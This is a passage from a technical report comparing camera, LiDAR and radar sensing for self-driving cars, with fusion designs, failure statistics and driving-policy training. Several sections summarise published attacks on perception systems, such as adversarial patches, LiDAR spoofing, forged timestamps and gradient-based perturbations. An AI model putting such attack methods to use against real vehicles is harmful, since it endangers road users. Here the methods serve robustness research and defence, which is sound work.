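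These findings conflict less than they seem to, because 905 nm does better at equal power, while a buyer compares finished sensors, each at its own permitted power. The figure for heavy rain also comes from a theoretical model, and Li and colleagues point out that its developers never checked it by experiment. A carmaker choosing between the two wavelengths should test both units in the same rain and fog.

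The LiDARs described so far are pulsed. A continuous-wave LiDAR sends out a steady beam whose frequency rises at a constant rate S, and mixes the echo with the outgoing light. The echo left the sensor earlier, so its frequency is lower by

f = 2RS / c

which gives the distance R. The Doppler effect adds a shift of 2v/λ, or about 26 MHz at 20 m/s and 1550 nm. The sensor sweeps its frequency up and then down to separate the two effects, so it measures speed directly, as a radar does. It responds only to light that matches its own beam, so sunlight and other cars' LiDARs disturb it little. For the same reason, an attacker cannot fool it simply by firing laser pulses, as Cao and colleagues did with a pulsed unit. Aurora and Aeva, two makers of such LiDARs, use 1550 nm, so their sensors share that wavelength's losses in water.

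An ordinary car radar measures the direction of an echo poorly. The narrowest angle it can resolve, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a 10 cm antenna this is about 2.2°, or 2 m at a distance of 50 m, so the echoes from a pedestrian and a parked car next to them merge. An imaging radar combines the signals from many small antennas to act like one larger antenna. An effective width of 40 cm would narrow the angle to about half a degree, which is still about 35 times coarser than the angle covered by one pixel of a camera with 3,840 pixels across 60°.

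| Improvement | Effect on noise and weather | Effect on attacks | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More camera pixels | More detail at a distance | Little protection; an attacker who can alter the whole image gains more values to change | Less light per pixel on a chip of the same size |
| Wider dynamic range | Helps in low sun and tunnels | A dazzling attack needs a brighter light | Possible blur from combined exposures |
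| More LiDAR beams | More points on small or distant objects | An attacker must fake or remove more points | More data and a higher price |
| Stronger LiDAR pulses | Longer range in clear air, a little more in fog | Little | Eye-safety limits |
| Continuous-wave LiDAR | Resists sunlight and other LiDARs; measures speed | Resists simple false pulses | Much dearer than pulsed LiDAR in 2020, according to Li and colleagues |
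| Imaging radar | Separates objects better in fog and darkness | An attacker must also imitate the right direction | Still coarser than LiDAR or a camera |

LiDAR prices have fallen considerably. Fortune (2016) put the cost of a unit at about $8,000. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said a solid-state LiDAR, which has no spinning parts, costs $500, according to Teslarati. Four units at that price would cost $2,000, but a long-range model costs more, and each LiDAR also needs wiring, cleaning and computing power.

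### The suites on the road in 2026

Tesla used cameras with a forward radar until 2021, when it began removing the radar, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's Cybercab, which went into volume production in April 2026, as having eight cameras and no LiDAR or radar.

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, and Waymo (2024) gives its range as up to 500 m. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five LiDARs, according to Electrek. Waymo cut the total number of sensors by 42% but says the new system sees better because each camera has more pixels and covers a wider part of the scene. Short-range LiDARs around the car measure the distance to objects such as a cyclist or an opening door with centimetre accuracy.

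Most other robotaxi companies also combine cameras, LiDAR and radar (Contrary Research, 2025). Zoox, owned by Amazon, adds thermal cameras. In 2025, Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, which runs on Mobileye's driving system, had 13 cameras, nine LiDARs and five radars. The Chinese carmaker BYD introduced a range of driver-assistance systems that year, with cameras and radar on its cheaper cars and LiDAR on more expensive ones.

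### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's first argument is that roads are built for people, who drive by sight, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. Dolgov partly agrees, saying in his talk that cameras are a reasonable choice for a company that wants only to roughly match human drivers or to build an assistance product. The argument may even support a somewhat higher goal, because many human crashes come from inattention, as in Tempe, and software isn't distracted by phones.

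People can drive by sight, but this doesn't show that today's cameras and networks see as well as an attentive person. Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. According to CleanTechnica (2026), NHTSA has raised concerns that Tesla's software fails to detect such conditions or warn the driver. People also drive badly in fog and at night, so a company that wants to do much better than people in those conditions cannot use human driving as evidence that cameras are enough.

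Musk's second argument is that disagreement between sensors makes driving riskier. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post that Electrek (2025) quoted. He said that Tesla had turned off its radars to improve safety.

Disagreement between sensors is a problem for simple software. Suppose a camera and a radar each raise one false alarm per 50,000 km and miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will brake needlessly about once per 25,000 km, four times the limit in the specimen requirement. If it brakes only when both do, it will miss about 2 pedestrians in 1,000. Ordinary radar adds to the problem because it measures height poorly and can mistake a bridge over the road for a stopped vehicle.

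Software can give the camera less weight at night and the LiDAR less weight in fog, and it can slow the car when the two disagree. If a car has only cameras and they all fail in the same glare, there may be no disagreement to trigger the slowdown.

Tesla's record after it dropped radar doesn't settle the point. Tesla at first limited automatic steering to 75 mph on its camera-only cars, and Electrek (2022) reported that it kept a limit until May 2022. The company claimed that these cars had maintained or improved their active safety compared with radar-equipped ones (Thubron, *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*). Even if that is right, Tesla was updating its software at the same time, and its old radar was much coarser than a current imaging radar. Musk also argued against LiDAR by saying that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Waymo had been testing on highways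 in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, according to Futurism.

Cost was a strong argument against LiDAR when a sensor cost $8,000, but at $500 it is a weak reason to leave LiDAR out of a robotaxi. Teslarati's *Tesla pulls back the curtain on Cybercab mass production* (2026) reported that Musk has said a Cybercab will sell for under $30,000. Four LiDARs at $500 each would add about 7% to that price. Over a working life of 300,000 miles, they would cost less than one cent a mile, compared with the operating cost of about 20 cents a mile that Musk expects. The extra cost matters more for a private car, which covers far fewer miles, and for a company that plans to build two million cars a year.

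Tesla's final argument is that its large fleet supplies training data. According to GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot*, Tesla moved the Model 3 and Model Y to cameras before its other models in 2021 because it sold more of them and could gather data faster. A large fleet helps with rare objects, such as an overturned trailer, that a small fleet might never encounter. But if too little light reached the camera to distinguish an animal from the road, more recordings cannot recover the missing detail. They can only improve the network's guess from the surrounding pixels and earlier frames.

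The fleet has not yet given Tesla a lead in driverless operation either. By July 2026 its robotaxis had covered 380,000 miles with paying customers and no safety monitor in the car, while Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). These figures measure deployment, not crash rates.

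### Waymo's case for three kinds of sensor

In his August talk, Dolgov said that with weak sensing the safety curve "flattens out way too early" for a company that wants its cars to be far safer than human drivers. He also described an "exponential ladder of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about ten times as much work.

A simple model shows why the curve would flatten. Let s be the share of encounters in which the sensors record too little for any software to find the pedestrian in time, and a the share of the remaining encounters in which the software fails. The total miss rate is

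P(miss) = s + (1 − s) · a

Suppose glare or darkness makes s equal to 2 in 100,000. If engineers cut the software's failures from 100 per 100,000 to 10 and then to 1, the total falls from 102 to 12 and then to 3. Further work on the software cannot bring the total below 2, which is twice the specimen requirement's limit of 1 in 100,000. Adding a sensor that works in glare or darkness reduces s.

The logic is sound, but the model does not give the size of s, and Dolgov gave no figure for it in the quoted passages. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer. A camera-only company can lower s by using better cameras or by keeping its cars off the road late at night, as Tesla does in Austin. If s is small enough on the roads and at the hours the company has chosen, cameras alone could meet the requirement. Tesla would need to demonstrate this with tests in darkness and glare, since an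 average over mostly sunny miles would hide poor performance in those conditions.

Waymo's sensor suite is also limited in dense fog. LiDAR and cameras have short range there, so the car depends on radar to detect a pedestrian, but radar returns few points. The car therefore has to slow down in such fog, just as it must near a parked SUV that could hide a child.

Combining cameras with radar is a cheaper middle option. Radar helps most when the car is following other vehicles on a motorway, especially in fog. It helps less with pedestrians, whose echoes are weaker and can merge with those of nearby cars, so at night the system still depends mainly on the camera to recognise them. Imaging radar reduces this weakness, but a maker who relies on it should test whether it detects children next to parked cars.

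The table assumes that the software has already met the requirement in good conditions.

| Operational design domain | Cameras only | Cameras and radar | Cameras, LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance with an attentive driver | Suitable when the driver can see well | Suitable; better at judging closing speed | Suitable, but hard to justify on a cheap car |
| Driverless, city, up to 60 km/h, clear daylight | Possible if tests in low sun meet the miss limit | Possible on the same condition | Suitable |
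| Driverless, city, at night | Doubtful for dark or small objects | Good for vehicles, doubtful for pedestrians and animals | Suitable with a fine-grained LiDAR |
| Driverless, motorway, 110 km/h | Doubtful, since distance estimates are poor at 93 to 132 m | Good for moving vehicles, doubtful for debris | Suitable if the LiDAR reaches 132 m on a 10% target |
| Driverless, heavy rain or falling snow | Unsuitable at normal speed | Possible at reduced speed on roads closed to pedestrians | Possible at reduced speed, with sensor cleaning |
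| Driverless, fog with visibility below 40 m | Unsuitable | Unsuitable where there may be pedestrians | Very low speed only, or stop somewhere safe |

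## Combining the sensors

The planner needs a single list of objects, so a car with cameras, LiDAR and radar has to merge their data. The method matters most when one sensor is wrong. Some methods of merging camera and LiDAR data detect no objects when the LiDAR fails, even though the camera still works.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion merges the data at the detector's input. One way is to project the LiDAR points onto the camera image and fill the gaps between them, so that every pixel has a distance as well as a colour. Another is to attach to each LiDAR point the image information from the pixel it falls on. Both lose information, as Liu, Tang and colleagues explain in *BEVFusion* (2022). Projecting the points onto the image distorts the scene's geometry, because neighbouring pixels can belong to objects tens of metres apart. Attaching image information to the points discards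 most of the image, because a 32-beam LiDAR has points for less than 5% of the features that the image network extracts.

Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor, then matches boxes that lie close together and combines their confidences. Suppose half of all candidate boxes are real, and the camera and LiDAR detectors each give an 80% probability of a pedestrian, or odds of 4 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the two always make the same errors, the second score adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Late fusion also loses weak evidence, because a faint outline in the image and a few LiDAR points may each fall below their own detector's threshold even when together they would be enough for a detection.

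Middle fusion gives each sensor its own network for the first stages. It then merges the features, the numbers in which a network encodes edges, shapes and textures, before detecting any objects. Many recent detectors merge them on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings seen from above. The version by Liu and colleagues works as follows:

1. A network reduces each of six camera images to a grid of 32 by 88 features.
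2. For each feature, the network estimates the probability of 118 possible distances, half a metre apart. The software places a copy of the feature at each distance along the line of sight, scaled by its probability.
3. The software adds up the copies that fall in each 0.4 m cell of the map. A second network fills a matching map from the LiDAR points.
4. The software stacks the two maps, and a further network evens out small misalignments and finds the objects.

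Step 2 produces about 2 million copies per frame. Adding them up used to take more than 500 ms, which would use up all of the reaction time assumed earlier. Liu and colleagues cut the time for the entire image-to-map conversion to 12 ms without changing its result.

The map is only as accurate as the distance estimates and the camera calibration. If a knock turns a camera by 1°, the features of a pedestrian 50 m away shift 0.9 m to one side, about two cells from her position in the LiDAR data.

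A separate paper by Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), also called *BEVFusion*, combined a camera network with three LiDAR detectors. The paper's scores on nuScenes show how much each part contributes.

| LiDAR detector | Camera alone (mAP) | LiDAR alone (mAP) | Both (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 22.9% | 35.1% | 53.5% |
| CenterPoint | 27.1% | 57.1% | 64.2% |
| TransFusion-L | 22.7% | 64.9% | 67.9% |

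Adding six cameras raised the score of the weakest LiDAR detector by 18.4 points and that of the strongest by only 3.0. Replacing PointPillars with TransFusion-L on the same LiDAR data raised the score by 29.8 points. On this benchmark, a better algorithm therefore improved the score more than a second type of sensor did. The main reason to carry a second sensor, though, is the small share of encounters where the first one records too little, and the average score does not measure how much the second sensor helps in those encounters.

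The three designs also differ in what happens when a sensor fails. If the software attaches image data to LiDAR points and the points disappear, it has nothing to attach the data to. Some middle-fusion detectors have the same weakness. TransFusion, for example, uses LiDAR to propose objects and then looks up image data for each proposal, so it may never propose an object the LiDAR misses. For this reason, Liang and colleagues built their camera network to work without LiDAR. When they randomly removed the LiDAR points from half of the objects, and trained for such losses, their detector scored 15.7 to 28.9 points higher than the others they tested.

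With late fusion, if one detector fails, the other works exactly as before. Late fusion can also be nearly as accurate as middle fusion. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports nuScenes scores of 66.7% for a late-fusion detector and 67.3% to 72.1% for four middle-fusion detectors.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separating the sensors completely. One channel would use cameras and another would use radar and LiDAR, and each would be able to drive the car safely on its own. The paper points out that sensors with overlapping views are redundant but not independent if one fused channel processes all their data. Its proposal removes the shared software, but some events still affect both channels.

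### Why two sensors rarely fail independently

Suppose a camera channel and a LiDAR channel each miss 1 encounter in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. The specimen requirement allows 10 misses per million, so the pair would meet it.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent sensors or channels. If p is each channel's miss rate and β is the share of its misses that have a common cause, then

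P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5%, the first term is 50 per million and the second is 0.9. The pair therefore misses about 51 pedestrians per million, five times the limit. Adding a third sensor that shares the same causes would remove most of the 0.9 but none of the 50. To meet the limit, the maker would have to cut the shared causes from 5% to about 0.9% of failures or make each channel fail one-fifth as often.

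Real detectors tend to miss the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes and checked 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of them and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, the share missed by both would have been 21.3%, but it was 31.2%.

These rates are far above 1 in 1,000 because they are for single frames and include distant and partly hidden objects. Distance explains some of the overlap, since both detectors do worse far away, but not all of it. Within 10 m, the two detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected from their separate miss rates if their misses were independent.

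Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify camera, LiDAR and radar faults by origin. They warn that redundancy may not be enough when faults are correlated, corrupt data before fusion, or affect calibration. The table applies this to a camera and a LiDAR on one car.

| Shared cause | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | Both lose range | Radar and a lower speed |
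| Rain, ice or mud | Covers both sensors' windows | Sensors in different places, with separate cleaning |
| Common mounting | A knock turns both, so they agree with each other but misplace every object | Separate mounts, or a check against a map |
| Common training data | Both detectors miss an object that the data lack | Separately collected data and tests on rare objects |
| Common clock | The software merges data from different moments | Protected timestamps and a check on how old the data are |
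| Common computer or power supply | Both stop at once | A second computer and supply |

Common training data is the hardest of these causes to measure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes from preliminary results that perception networks may not fail independently even when they use different data sources. Those tests did not compare cameras with LiDAR, and the errors of these two sensors may overlap less. But if neither detector's training data included a person in a carnival costume, the physical differences between the sensors may not help detect one.

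A clock fault can make the combined result wrong even when each sensor works correctly. Fusion software pairs an image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest, without checking that their contents match. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues assumed an attacker who had broken into the car's internal network and could alter those timestamps. The software then paired a new image with an old scan.

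An attack that delayed LiDAR data by one frame cut the mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. Strict scoring may account for part of that. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, another car moves 1.7 m in a tenth of a second. A 4.5 m box displaced by that much has an intersection over union of only 45% with the true box, so a detected car counts as missed under a 70% threshold. However, the attack also caused collisions and needless braking in simulations of Autoware, an open-source driving system. An ordinary software delay could cause similar failures.

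### Accepting either detection or requiring both

As in the earlier camera and radar example, braking when either sensor reports an obstacle reduces misses but adds false alarms, and braking only when both report one has the opposite effect. In that example, the sensors' errors were assumed to be independent. The rates of misses and false alarms change when the same cause affects both sensors.

Suppose each sensor has the same miss and false-alarm rates as in that example, but 5% of its misses and 5% of its false alarms have a cause shared with the other sensor. Steam that looks solid to both, for instance, would cause a shared false alarm. Unrelated false alarms almost never coincide, so the stricter rule removes nearly all of them and leaves the shared ones.

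| Rule for braking | Misses per million encounters | False alarms per million km |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 20 |
| Either of two sensors | 51 | 39 |
| Both of two sensors | 1,949 | 1 |
| At least two of three sensors | 53 | 1 |
| Limit in the specimen requirement | 10 | 10 |

With two sensors, neither rule meets both limits. The two-out-of-three rule comes close to the better result in each column, but this result is for three equally good sensors whose shared failures affect all three. Radar is much worse than LiDAR or cameras at recognising pedestrians, so a real car would miss more than the table suggests. But if the radar keeps working in fog, fewer causes would disable all three sensors.

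The counts by Cao, Jaber and colleagues show how much the rule matters for real detectors. On nuScenes, at least one of the two detectors found 62.9% of labelled pedestrians, while both found only 28.4%. The camera added the most for small objects: it alone found 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, but only 2.9% of trucks. The study did not count false alarms, so it does not show how many came with the extra detections.

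The rule also determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an object, an attacker can cause false braking by making one sensor report an object that isn't there (an injection attack), but has to fool both to hide a pedestrian (a removal attack). If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an object, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian. A manufacturer can reduce this tradeoff by having the car slow gently when one sensor detects an object and brake hard only when both do, provided the gentle braking starts early enough.

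### Attacks on one sensor of a fused pair

Early and middle fusion have no explicit rule of this kind. The network learns during training how to weigh the two inputs, and researchers have to test what it does when one of them is false.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this type in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*. They built four versions of YOLOv4, a common image detector, to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in front-camera images. The first used only the image, and the second used only a depth map made from LiDAR points. The third used early fusion, taking both as one five-layer image. The fourth had separate networks for image and depth and merged their features near the end. The paper calls this late fusion, but in this report's terms it is middle fusion.

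They trained every version from scratch to keep earlier training on images from biasing the fusion networks towards the camera. For the main results they used the Waymo Open Dataset, training on a tenth of its frames and testing on 202 frames, one from each validation sequence. They report very similar findings on KITTI, where they also tested an older fusion detector, AVOD.

Without an attack, early fusion had a mAP of 0.361 and middle fusion 0.350. The image-only version had 0.322 and the LiDAR-only version 0.238.

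The attacker in these tests had access to the network's parameters and could alter one sensor's data, either by changing each pixel's colour slightly or by moving each LiDAR point a short distance. The changes were made either everywhere or only on cars. Wang and colleagues computed them with projected gradient descent, which repeats the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues in small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. They also tested attackers without access to the parameters.

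The fusion versions usually kept more of their accuracy than the corresponding single-sensor versions. The difference was greatest for changes to the whole image and changes to the LiDAR data. Early fusion withstood whole-image attacks much better than either the camera alone or middle fusion, but the two fusion methods were nearly equal against the other kinds of attack.

The team then tried the usual defence, adversarial training. For each batch of training data, the software first computes a perturbation that makes the network's answer worse, and then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. In the notation used earlier, with δ for the perturbation, the aim is

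θ* = arg min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part looks for the worst perturbation within the size limit, and the outer part looks for the network parameters that do best, on average, against such perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple form of this when they trained their network on altered digits. Finding the true worst case takes many steps, so Wang and colleagues used a faster one-step approximation. They allowed changes of 2 colour levels per pixel in the image and 0.3 m per point in the LiDAR data.

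For the fusion networks, training against attacks on a single sensor often did more harm than good:

- Training on whole-image attacks cut early fusion's mAP on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made early fusion weaker against image attacks, except for very strong ones that defeated every version.
- The same training sharply reduced resistance to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks usually weakened the networks against image attacks too, but by less.
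- Training on attacks limited to cars did less damage. With LiDAR perturbations, early fusion kept a clean mAP of 0.338, compared with 0.301 after training on perturbations of the whole point cloud.
- Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided some of these losses, but the gain in robustness was small.

The second result probably occurs because a network trained with false images and true LiDAR data learns to depend on the LiDAR, so an attack on the LiDAR does more damage. This does not explain why image training made early fusion weaker against image attacks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Their networks' predictions became so conservative that some networks drew a box far larger than the car inside it.

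The experiment's test set of 202 frames is too small to rank 0.361 above 0.350 with much confidence, and the detectors only drew boxes in the image and did not locate objects on the road. A roadside laser also cannot move every LiDAR point at will. The harm to the other sensor is still worth checking for in a current system, because a developer who tests only the hardened input would miss it.

### Whether current models still lean on one sensor

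In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six more modern camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone. They designed printable patches and tested them on 375 nuScenes frames, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged.

A patch on the road, away from any object, sharply reduced the accuracy of two of the six detectors, both called BEVFusion. The mAP of the version by Liang and colleagues fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and its average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. The mAP of the version by Liu and colleagues fell from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four detectors' results barely changed. A patch on the target object worked against all six, lowering the object's average detection score by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156. The same score fell by 90% for a camera-only detector, so correct LiDAR data gave the target little protection.

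In a further test, Cheng and colleagues photographed people in the same positions as the pedestrians in 30 dataset frames and replaced the original images with these photographs. A physical patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. This test is closer to a real attack, but the LiDAR data still came from the original drive and no car was moving.

The result is more surprising because detectors of this type depend mainly on LiDAR. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that BEVFusion's mAP fell from 67.9% to between 12.4% and 50.3%, depending on how the LiDAR malfunctioned. *LiteFusion* (2025) describes excessive reliance on LiDAR as a weakness of current designs and proposes a camera-based detector that uses LiDAR as an aid. *MambaFusion* (2026) was trained with one sensor sometimes switched off, but it still kept 85.2%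 of its mAP without cameras and only 67.3% without LiDAR.

The sensor that matters most can depend on the task. In timing attacks by Shahriar and colleagues, delaying the camera by three frames cut a fusion tracker's accuracy by 73%, while the object detectors they tested were far more sensitive to LiDAR delays. A manufacturer therefore has to test detection and tracking separately.

Recent remedies have helped only modestly. *SARFusion* (2026) observes that most fusion detectors still combine their inputs in a fixed way and rarely adapt to how reliable each sensor is in a given scene. Cao, Jaber and colleagues gave four detectors a map of where each sensor tends to succeed. This raised TransFusion's mAP by 1.3 points, but GAFusion, which already adapts more, gained only 0.1, possibly by chance. The map does not account for weather or light. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion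 Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, added a small correcting network after fusion and gained 4.4 points in low light, but only 1.2% when cameras dropped out. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports better results than earlier shared-map designs when a sensor is missing or corrupted. These studies tested faults and accuracy, so they do not show how the detectors would respond to an attacker.

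Making a detector robust to the loss of LiDAR may make it more vulnerable to false images. Liang and colleagues made their camera network independent so that it could find objects without LiDAR, but a patch on the road could then disrupt detection across the whole scene. The same kind of patch had no effect on TransFusion, which uses the image mainly where LiDAR data indicate a possible object, but TransFusion depends heavily on LiDAR. The six detectors tested are too few to prove this trade-off. UVTR, one of the four that resisted the road patch, also merges features in a shared 3D grid, so the shared grid alone cannot explain the vulnerability.

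Attackers can also exploit the dependence on LiDAR. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a LiDAR spoofing attack that defeated all eight detection algorithms tested, including those that use sensor fusion. It also covers objects shaped to fool LiDAR and cameras at the same time.

A carmaker can run a simple LiDAR-only detector alongside the fused one and let it trigger braking for close objects in the car's path. A patch that fools the camera cannot affect this second detector. If the LiDAR fails, the fused detector can still use the cameras, but it is much less accurate, so the car should slow down. The second detector adds its own false alarms, which the carmaker has to count against the limit in the requirement.

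## Training a driving policy on camera and LiDAR input

A driving policy is a learned function that maps sensor input to steering and speed, or to a planned path. It can replace the chain from object detector to planner with a single network trained end to end. The network uses the fusion designs described above but does not have to produce a list of objects. After the Tempe crash, investigators could see in the logs that the software kept changing its label for the woman. A policy may have no labels to log, so engineers have to judge a damaged sensor's effect largely from how the car drives.

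### Learning by imitation

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert driver. The training data pair the sensor readings at each moment with what the expert did next. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to Enhance Traffic Rule Compliance of Imitation Learning*, use a common version. Their network predicts a few waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next moments, and two simple feedback controllers turn these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Training reduces the loss

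L = Σ ‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖₁, for t = 1 to T

Here wₜ is the expert's t-th waypoint and ŵₜ is the network's. The bars stand for the sideways error plus the forward error. If the network puts each of four waypoints 0.2 m too far to the left, the loss is 0.8.

The expert can be a person or, in a simulator, a program that reads the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Either can make mistakes, which the policy then copies. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a low loss does not guarantee good driving. A waypoint half a metre too far forward adds 0.5 to the loss both on an empty road and at a red light, where it may put the front of the car into crossing traffic.

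### Why small errors compound

A good driver rarely drifts to the edge of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from there and few examples of steering back. When the policy drives, its own small errors take the car there. The input is then unlike the training data, so the next error is likely to be larger and take the car farther off course.

Suppose a policy makes T decisions in a drive and each has a probability ε of being the first mistake. The expected number of bad decisions is about εT if the car recovers at once, and about εT²/2 if every decision after the first mistake is also bad. With ten decisions a second for one minute and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is about 0.06 with immediate recovery and 18 with no recovery. If the car needs one second to recover, it is about 0.6. Teaching a policy that never recovers to do so within a second would therefore remove about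 97% of its bad decisions, even if first mistakes stayed equally common.

Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VISTA 2.0*, built a simulator that supplies the missing views. It starts from about three hours of real driving by day and night, in sun and rain, and generates what the sensors would have recorded from a position slightly off the recorded path. For a camera, it projects the image into 3D and then back into the new view. For LiDAR, it works in four steps:

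1. The software shifts and turns the recorded points to match the car's new position.
2. It removes points that a nearer surface would now hide.
3. A network fills the gaps between the remaining points.
4. The software samples the filled-in scene along the directions in which the real LiDAR fires.

VISTA also simulates an event camera, whose pixels send a signal only when their brightness changes and can do so more than 10,000 times a second.

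For each sensor, Amini and colleagues compared a policy that had only copied the human driver with one trained in the VISTA simulator. The simulator started the car off-centre or at an angle, and a controller that knew the car's exact position supplied the correct steering. Each policy used a single sensor and controlled only the steering. The table gives the error on recordings and the crash rate for daytime driving. The last column shows how often the car recovered when it started up to 2 m off-centre and 30° off course.

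| Sensor and training | Squared steering error on recordings (×10⁻⁵) | Crash rate in simulator | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, imitation | 0.64 | 8.0% | 27% |
| Camera, VISTA | 3.01 | 0.2% | 90% |
| LiDAR, imitation | 0.92 | 66.4% | 16% |
| LiDAR, VISTA | 7.35 | 33.4% | 83% |
| Event camera, imitation | 0.18 | 48.6% | 0% |
| Event camera, VISTA | 20.75 | 16.6% | 90% |

For all three sensors, the imitation policies made smaller errors on recordings than the VISTA-trained policies but crashed more often. The camera imitation policy's squared error of 0.64 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a typical error of 0.0025 per metre in path curvature. If that error persisted in one direction, the car would be 2 m to the side after 40 m, or 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h. VISTA counts it as a crash when the car is more than 2 m from the human driver's path. The VISTA-trained policies had learned to steer back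 when the car drifted from that path.

An open-loop test can miss this problem almost entirely. At night, the imitation policies for the camera and the event camera had similar errors on recordings, 0.15 and 0.26 in the table's units, but crash rates of 0.8% and 82.8%. When a car turns, the whole scene sweeps across the event camera, so a policy can infer the current steering from this motion and repeat it without using the road's shape. That works on a recording, where a person is steering, but in a closed loop the policy repeats its own last command. Amini and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting random steering movements before recording the correct command. On a test track, the safety driver intervened an average of 28 times with the imitation policy, 18 times after ordinary VISTA training and 6.5 times after training with the random movements.

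The track tests used a full-size Lexus and covered 45 km in total, with three trials for each policy. With both camera and LiDAR input, the VISTA-trained policies did significantly better than the imitation policies, as they had in the simulator.

The LiDAR policy crashed about as often at night (33.0%) as by day, as expected of a sensor that supplies its own light. The camera policy almost never crashed in either condition. Staying in a lane depends on seeing painted lines and road edges, which a camera records in more detail than LiDAR does. The test did not measure how well the policies detect dark obstacles, where LiDAR has its main advantage.

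### Learning from rewards and costs

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, receives a numerical reward at each step, and changes to increase the total. Its training data includes its own mistakes, so it learns what happens after it reaches the edge of the lane. It also crashes many times while learning, so training normally takes place in a simulator. Zhou and colleagues add that the method needs a great deal of experience and that a good reward is hard to design.

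One way to make crashes count is to keep them out of the reward and set a limit on them. The policy π then has to solve

maximise E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cₜ] ≤ κ

Rₜ is the reward at step t, Cₜ is the cost of anything unsafe at that step, and κ is the maximum total cost allowed. The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so later events count less. If γ is 0.99 and the policy acts ten times a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

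*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) gives the car one point for each metre of progress and ten for arriving, and subtracts points for leaving the lane's centre or pointing the wrong way. Each step in which the car collides or is off the road adds a cost of 2. The Waymo scenarios average about 130 m, so a successful drive can earn around 130 points. If the designers had subtracted the cost from the reward, one collision would have cancelled only 2 m of progress. The separate limit on cost avoids this, although the designers still have to choose κ.

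### Hiding sensors during training

A policy with several sensors may come to depend on only one, as many fusion detectors depend on LiDAR. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, proposed Sensor Dropout, which hides whole sensors at random during training. They used reinforcement learning in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with three inputs: the car's state (including speed and position relative to the centre of the track), a laser scan with 19 distances, and small camera images.

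Three inputs can be on or off in seven ways if at least one stays on. The software picks one of the seven, sets the features of the hidden inputs to zero, and multiplies the remaining features by

α = number of features from all inputs / number from active inputs

The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so when the software hid the camera, it multiplied the remaining features by about 8.3. This scaling keeps the total signal to the later layers at about its usual size.

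When the team added mild random noise, the policy's score fell by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. Part of that difference may come from fusion itself, because the baseline used a controller to choose between three single-sensor policies. Tests with blocked sensors more directly compared fused policies with and without Sensor Dropout. The policy without it performed much worse after losing the camera, while the policy with it could keep driving even without the camera and laser.

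That last result is due in large part to the race track having no other cars or obstacles. The remaining input included the car's position relative to the centre of the track, so the car could follow the track without seeing it. On a city street, the car's own state gives no information about pedestrians.

Losing a sensor can also make the steering jerk, because the policy may react differently to each combination of inputs. Liu and colleagues added a second loss that penalises these differences. With one of their two learning algorithms, Sensor Dropout reduced the variance in steering between combinations from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the second loss reduced it to 0.014.

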